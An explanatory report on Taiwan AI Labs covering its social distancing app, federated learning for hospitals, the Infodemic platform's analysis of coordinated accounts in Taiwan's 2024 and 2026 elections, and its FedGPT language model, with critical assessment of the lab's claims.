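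The app was finished in April 2020, but the CDC held it back because of privacy concerns, according to *Social Distancing App helps with the coronavirus prevention*, from the immigration agency's NIA Global News. Taiwan also had few infections at the time. The app launched publicly on 14 May 2021, during a sudden outbreak. *Taiwan Social Distancing app available for download* (2021), from Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare, credits the lab, the CDC and a government cyber security taskforce.

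Unlike the 2020 design, the released version used the exposure notification system that Apple and Google had built into their phones, according to the survey study *High Acceptance of COVID-19 Tracing Technologies in Taiwan*. Taiwan CDC's *「臺灣社交距離 App」常見問答集* (2021), a set of questions and answers for users, gave a shorter storage period of 14 days and stated that neither the government nor the developer kept a database of personal information. At the launch, the Taipei Times described alerts about past contact with a confirmed case but mentioned no warning for people standing too close. If the released app lacked that warning, the model's pessimistic result for contact tracing alone applied to it, rather than the hopeful one.

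The app had passed 800,000 downloads by the end of launch week, when users could enter a draw for NT$500 supermarket vouchers, according to OCAC News. *台灣社交距離APP上傳率僅0.5%*, from the fact-checking community Cofacts, preserves a news report of 29 uploads among 5,488 confirmed cases, or about 0.5%. The report quotes an emergency doctor who said they had met countless infected patients and the app had never gone off. *Taiwan launches social distancing app*, a discussion thread on the Forumosa website, quotes another news report that also gives 29 uploads.

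One report gives more than four million downloads and the other more than eight million. The lower figure is easier to believe, because the Taipei Times reported that the health minister, Chen Shih-chung, put the total at about six million in April 2022. The difference hardly matters, because there were so few uploads that the phones had almost nothing to compare their records with. Users could not conclude much from receiving no warning.

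The government tried again when the more contagious Omicron variant arrived, and Chen hoped for more than 12 million users. In a letter of 29 April, the Central Epidemic Command Center (2022) asked government bodies to have their staff install the app and keep Bluetooth on, and said that confirmed cases should upload their identifiers. Taiwan CDC's *Function of uploading random code through Contact Tracing Self-Reporting System* (2022) reports that an update in August made uploading simpler. The update addressed the main weakness of 2021, but it came 15 months after the launch. There are no published figures for how many people uploaded afterwards or how many infections the app prevented.

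## Federated learning, disinformation research and language models, 2020 to 2026

Taiwan AI Labs wanted to leave hospital records where they were, much as its social distancing app did with contact data, and from 2020 it made privacy central to how it described itself. According to the lab, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international policy forum, invited it to join that year. The lab promoted "Taiwan Federated Learning" as a way to protect privacy and human rights while developing AI products quickly. In 2022 it gave a talk at the NIH, Tu's former employer, and joined a panel on technology and ethics at RightsCon, a digital rights conference. By November 2025 the lab said it had brought "trustworthy AI" to finance, health care, media and government.

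### How federated learning works

The usual way to train a medical model is to collect scans from many hospitals in one place. Federated learning sends the model to the hospitals instead:

1. A central server gives every hospital the same model, which contains a large number of adjustable values called weights.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own scans, and this changes the weights.
3. The hospitals send their new weights back to the server. The scans stay where they are.
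4. The server averages the weights, counting hospitals with more scans more heavily, and sends out the improved model for another round.

Suppose three hospitals have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 scans. After a round of training, their values for one particular weight are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The server calculates:

(1,000 × 0.2 + 3,000 × 0.4 + 6,000 × 0.5) ÷ 10,000 = 0.44

A simple average would be about 0.37, so the largest hospital has pulled the result towards its own value. The server does the same for every weight in the model, often millions, over many rounds. If the largest hospital has unusual patients or scanners, the shared model may work less well for the other hospitals.

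The main benefit of federated learning is that it needs no central store of patient records, which a single break-in could expose. Hospitals also keep control of their own data, which matters in Taiwan, where many were reluctant to release records.

However, the weights can still reveal information about the scans. A simple model might multiply each pixel by a weight and add a constant. If a hospital trains it on one image, the correction to each weight is proportional to the model's error times that pixel's brightness, and the correction to the constant is proportional to the error alone. Anyone who sees both corrections can recover the image by dividing the first by the second. Real updates mix many scans and are much harder to reverse, but an attacker may still be able to tell whether a certain patient was in the training data.

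The average can also reveal what a single hospital sent. In the example, the two smaller hospitals could combine their figures and work out that the third had sent 0.5. Engineers can add random noise to the updates, which makes the model somewhat less accurate, or encrypt them so that the server can read only the total. Neither safeguard appears in the lab's published histories.

### The medical and industry alliances

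Taiwan AI Labs has published two versions of its history, which describe the alliances differently. In the older version, which survives in a copy from January 2026, the lab dates a "Taiwan Medical Learning Alliance" to 2020. Its partners were the cabinet's epidemic technology team and the Taiwan Clinical Trials Consortium. A broader Taiwan AI Federated Learning Alliance followed in 2021 with the National Development Council, the Financial Supervisory Commission, and the ministries of science, economic affairs, health, transport and culture.

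In the newer version, saved in April 2026, Taiwan AI Labs leaves out the 2020 alliance and the broad one. It lists a Taiwan Smart Healthcare Alliance, founded on 1 September 2021 to test medical AI across institutions, and a Taiwan Federated Learning Medical Alliance, founded on 4 November 2021. The lab does not explain the change, but the second alliance may be the 2020 one under a clearer translation, dated from its formal launch.

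Neither version names a member hospital or reports a measured result. A useful test would compare the shared model with models that each hospital trained alone, using patients from a hospital outside the group. DeepMets, the lab's best-known medical product, was already in clinical use in 2019, so its success shows little about the alliances. The alliances are good evidence of government support, but it is unclear whether federated training has produced better medical software.

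The broad alliance may also have achieved less than its 2021 launch suggested. La Razón reported that in December 2026 Tu told visiting journalists that public bodies, backed by President Lai Ching-te and the economy minister, supported creating a federated AI alliance. From that description, the project seems to have been either still getting started or starting again.

### How Infodemic finds coordinated accounts

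Between 2020 and 2023 the lab developed Infodemic, a platform that collects posts and comments from social media and looks for accounts that act together. The lab calls these clusters "troll groups", which Taipei Times (2023) defined as accounts "acting with a suspicious degree of synchronization".

The weekly *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* (2024) shows what behaviour the lab considered suspicious. Accounts in a group might comment far more than ordinary users, repeat the same text, be active at the same hours or comment soon after a post appeared, when comments are most likely to be seen. On Facebook, some accounts took turns sharing a link while others liked it, or several posted the same link in different discussion groups.

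One shared habit is little evidence of coordination, since thousands of people may comment under a president's post on the same evening. The evidence is stronger when the same accounts appear together hundreds of times, especially in obscure places. The threshold for flagging accounts is therefore important, but the lab's weekly report does not give one, or estimate how many genuine users the system flags by mistake.

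Language models sort the accounts' comments, more than a million a week, into themes and summarise them so that analysts don't have to read them all. The lab then compares the themes with coverage in five Chinese state outlets, including Xinhua and the Global Times. It scored two large Facebook groups at 42.6% and 37.2% similarity with state media and called this a high resemblance. Without a score for ordinary critics of the government, it is hard to know whether those numbers are high.

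### The presidential election of January 2024

Lai Ching-te of the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) won the presidential election of 13 January 2024 against Hou Yu-ih of the Kuomintang (KMT), which favours closer ties with China, and Ko Wen-je of the smaller Taiwan People's Party. In December 2023 the lab announced that troll groups had followed Chinese state media when it changed themes. Tu said those outlets had concentrated from September to November on portraying the DPP as pushing Taiwan towards war.

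For the week from 30 December to 6 January, the lab analysed 1,271 events, 9,357 media reports and about 2.23 million comments. Chinese state media accounted for 606 of the reports (6.5%). The lab attributed 41,733 comments (1.87%) to 3,495 troll accounts, or about 12 comments per account. Another passage in the same report gives smaller totals of 3,279 accounts and 1.49 million comments, and the difference is not explained.

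The accounts were much more prominent in a few places. They wrote 20.9% of the comments on the Facebook page of the departing president, Tsai Ing-wen, 7.0% on Lai's, 2.9% on Ko's and 1.8% on Hou's. The lab wrote that two groups, numbered 61009 and 61019, posted 81% of the comments on Tsai's page, but its table shows that they posted 81% of the *troll* comments there, or about 17% of all comments.

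The groups had very different politics:

| Group | Accounts | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook 61007 | 575 | Links criticising the Chinese Communist Party |
| Facebook 61009 | 439 | Attacks on Lai and the DPP, including warnings of war |
| Facebook 61019 | 170 | Attacks on both the DPP and the KMT, with some support for Lai |
| Facebook 61640 | 22 | Links criticising Lai's family home and the DPP's record on free speech |
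| PTT 60004 | 156 | Criticism of the DPP government and the economy |
| TikTok 74001 | 55 | Support for Ko, attacks on the DPP and laughing emojis |
| TikTok 74034 | 3 | Short cheers, mostly for Ko |

Group 61007 was the most active in sharing links, so some of the busiest coordinated accounts were hostile to Beijing. The last group consists of three accounts supporting a politician, and their owners could easily be fans.

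Group 61019 raises a more serious doubt. It is one of the two groups that the lab compared to Chinese state media, yet 9.1% of its comments that week attacked the KMT and 7.4% repeated Lai's slogan, "Choose the right person and walk the right path". The operators may have wanted to set the parties against each other, as the lab believed. It is just as possible that the software grouped real supporters of rival parties together because they argued on the same pages at the same times.

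The lab also considered it significant that group 61009 began on 6 September 2023, and connected the date to the billionaire Terry Gou's entry into the race. But groups 61019 and 61007 began on the same day, even though 61007 had opposite views on China. The simplest explanation is that the lab's data began then.

The evidence about a set of YouTube videos called "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen" is much stronger. After the researcher Austin Wang drew attention to the videos, which were probably AI-generated, the lab checked the accounts that had uploaded them. Most were created between 5 and 8 January and had uploaded nothing else. So many strangers are very unlikely to have done this independently.

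The Washington Times (2024) reported from a seminar at the lab that influence operators relied more on the mass distribution of selected stories and clips than on such videos. Tu said groups of troll accounts spread this material. He later told a panel at Columbia University that the lab had seen more of these accounts using short videos before the vote, according to Taipei Times (2024).

The lab published its full election study on 17 April 2024 and called it the first large-scale analysis of its kind to use language models. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported that the most common theme among messages echoing Chinese state media was an imminent military threat from China. GIJN took the finding from the Thomson Foundation's *AI and disinformation in Taiwan's 2024 election*, which used existing data from the lab and other organisations. These citations show that people found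 the study useful, but they don't independently confirm its findings.

### Who is behind the accounts

Infodemic can show that accounts behave alike much more easily than it can show who runs them, because outside researchers cannot normally see the login addresses, phone numbers or payments that platforms may have on record. The lab's case for a Chinese connection therefore depends heavily on themes and timing.

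Both are ambiguous. A Taiwanese opponent of the DPP may complain about the same things as Xinhua without taking instructions from anyone. The timing can also show state media repeating a Taiwanese argument. On 2 January 2024 KMT legislators accused DPP members of holding shares in the vaccine maker Medigen. Troll groups on PTT took up the story, and Chinese state media followed on 3 January. The lab also noted that PTT group 60004 was mostly active from nine to five on weekdays. This may indicate paid work, but Taiwan and China share a time zone, so the hours don't show which country the group worked from.

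Other researchers reached different conclusions about the size of the problem. In *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests*, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute identified at least two China-based operations but thought they probably had little effect on the integrity of the result. Wendiggensen (2025), in *The Real AI Race*, found no significant AI disinformation campaign from China and said AI-generated content had little impact because few people engaged with it. Doublethink Lab, another Taiwanese research group, saw more Chinese interference than before. Its analysts admitted that it was hard to separate manipulation from real public opinion, Taiwan News reported.

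These findings are compatible with the lab's if there was a lot of coordination but it had little effect on voters. The lab counted comments, so its weekly figures don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

### The local elections of November 2026

For its next major election report, the lab worked with the German Institute Taipei, which represents Germany in Taiwan, to study short videos in the 2026 local elections. According to SETN's *抹黑沈伯洋「藍色天空」手法全曝光！杜奕瑾揭641網軍跨戰場洗版* (2026), the report traced how allegations against the DPP politician Puma Shen (沈伯洋) spread from an anonymous website, Blue Sky 1010 (藍色天空1010).

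About 90% of the posts appeared in the last 72 hours before the vote, which left little time to answer them. The lab identified 641 coordinated accounts that rarely posted but commented heavily on Facebook. Some encouraged readers to ask Meta's AI assistant questions, apparently to get around moderation.

This time the lab concluded that the operation was mostly local. It found no involvement by Chinese state media and few posts from abroad. This conclusion makes the report more credible, because the lab often warns about foreign interference and could more easily have blamed it. The report doesn't identify who ran the website or who, if anyone, paid for the accounts.

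Shortly before the vote, the BBC and The Reporter, a Taiwanese news outlet, published stronger evidence of foreign involvement. They linked more than 500 AI-faked videos, which mainly targeted Lai and Shen, to a Chinese network, according to SETN's *數千萬觀看！AI深偽片狂攻賴清德、沈伯洋 BBC找到背後「真正兇手」* (2026). Clues such as simplified Chinese characters, which people in Taiwan don't normally use, led to a company in China. Taiwan's government reported nearly 2,700 accounts to Meta, which removed them all. Shen seems to have faced both a foreign campaign and a domestic one in the same election.

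### FedGPT

Taiwan AI Labs launched FedGPT on 26 January 2024. The lab describes it as a Traditional Chinese language model trained on more than 600 billion tokens, or word fragments. Organisations install it on their own machines and connect it to their documents. A 2025 version, FedGPT AgentTeam, adds speech and image recognition and lets staff set up automated tasks without writing code.

It is less clear what the model is built on. Taiwan AI Labs says AgentTeam's models had additional training on over 100 billion tokens of professional material from Taiwan, using 4,600 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. The lab doesn't name the existing model that this training started from. In 2024 Tu gave a speech in the United States about two open models for Taiwan, TAIDE and TAME, but the announcement doesn't connect either to FedGPT.

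These numbers allow a rough estimate of the model's size. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token. If the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed, 4,600 hours would be enough to train a model with roughly 11 billion parameters. That fits the lab's description of a "small-model architecture" and its claim that the standard version runs on a single chip.

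Early users included Taishin Bank, Dong Hwa University, Hualien Tzu Chi Hospital and Fu Jen Catholic University Hospital. The lab says one healthcare version learned the informal English abbreviations that medical staff use, so it could transcribe their conversations accurately. In June 2025 Tzu Chi University agreed to use the system as a round-the-clock teaching assistant.

The lab reported that the model scored 81.4 out of 100 on knowledge of Taiwan, against 44.3 for Qwen and 38.7 for DeepSeek, two Chinese models. It also claimed that the model scored lower for "Chinese ideological bias" than both Chinese and Western open models, but didn't give the figure. In its announcement, the lab didn't name the tests, specify which versions of the rival models were tested or cite any independent evaluation. The comparison also favored the lab's model, which had extra training on Taiwanese material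 and so ought to know more about Taiwan. A score for the original model would show how much the lab's training added.

According to the 2025 announcement, each customer keeps a copy of the model and adapts it to its own needs. The announcement does not mention customers exchanging updates to improve a shared model, so the arrangement is simpler than the federated learning that the product's name suggests. Local installation protects data, as long as customers are careful with the connections the product offers to Gmail, Slack and Google Drive.

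### The lab in late 2026

The two versions of the lab's history show how its priorities, or at least its marketing, changed. The older version, which calls the lab a nonprofit, lists the lab's own work by year, starting in 2017. Besides medical products, the list includes an AI news presenter, an award-winning audio service for a magazine and a singing platform that used performers' voices with their permission.

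The April 2026 version drops the founding, the nonprofit claim and almost all the cultural projects. Its headings cover defence technology, "cognitive security", economic security and AI law, and many entries explain why a development matters to businesses. Several have no stated connection to the lab, such as stronger protection for undersea cables in 2023 and the AI Fundamental Act, which took effect on 14 January 2026. A casual reader could easily mistake these government policies for the lab's achievements.

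Tu made a similar argument to the journalists in December 2026. La Razón reported that he called cognitive warfare, meaning attempts to influence how people think and decide, the biggest problem facing Taiwan. He also argued for data sovereignty, with local control over data, computing, infrastructure, governance and models. He warned that companies using ChatGPT were handing over their customers' data and business secrets and would end up working for the AI for free. The warning, which was also a sales argument for FedGPT, left out contracts that forbid an AI provider to train on a customer's data, although the provider still receives the data under such contracts.

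La Razón also reported that the organisation had about 2,000 members, without saying who they were. They are unlikely to be employees, since the lab had around a hundred engineers in 2020 and *Taiwan AILabs*, an entry in the online company directory village.do, lists 126 staff. The members may instead be people or organisations in the alliances.

According to the same article, the lab's directors include a former science and technology minister, whom it does not name. Chen Liang-gee, who announced the lab in 2017, is an obvious possibility, but other former ministers would also fit.

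The lab's government connections help explain why journalists describe it differently. In January 2024 The Washington Times called it nongovernmental, while Focus Taiwan's *'Troll groups' use missile alert debacle to influence election* (2024) called it "government-backed". Both descriptions can be true, since the lab is formally separate from the state but has worked with ministries and the courts, and publishes research on attacks against the party in power.

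Schneider's *Fabricating the Facts* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who work on disinformation in Taiwan, warns that watchdog groups are open to accusations of bias when they depend on particular funders. Schneider also argues that the language of warfare increases anxiety and polarisation, and ultimately helps the people spreading false information. The study is about Taiwan in general, but both warnings apply to the lab. The lab also has a commercial interest in fear of Chinese influence, which makes a product with low "Chinese ideological bias" easier to sell.

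The lab's best defence is that some of its findings were inconvenient for the government. When the defence ministry sent a mistaken missile alert in January 2024, the lab reported that fake accounts were promoting the government and the ruling party. In 2023 it also made a song with Reporters Without Borders, using AI voices of four presidential hopefuls from different camps to warn about forgeries. Neither example rules out bias in how the software selects suspicious accounts. Outside researchers could test for that if the lab gave them the underlying data and let them check a sample by hand.
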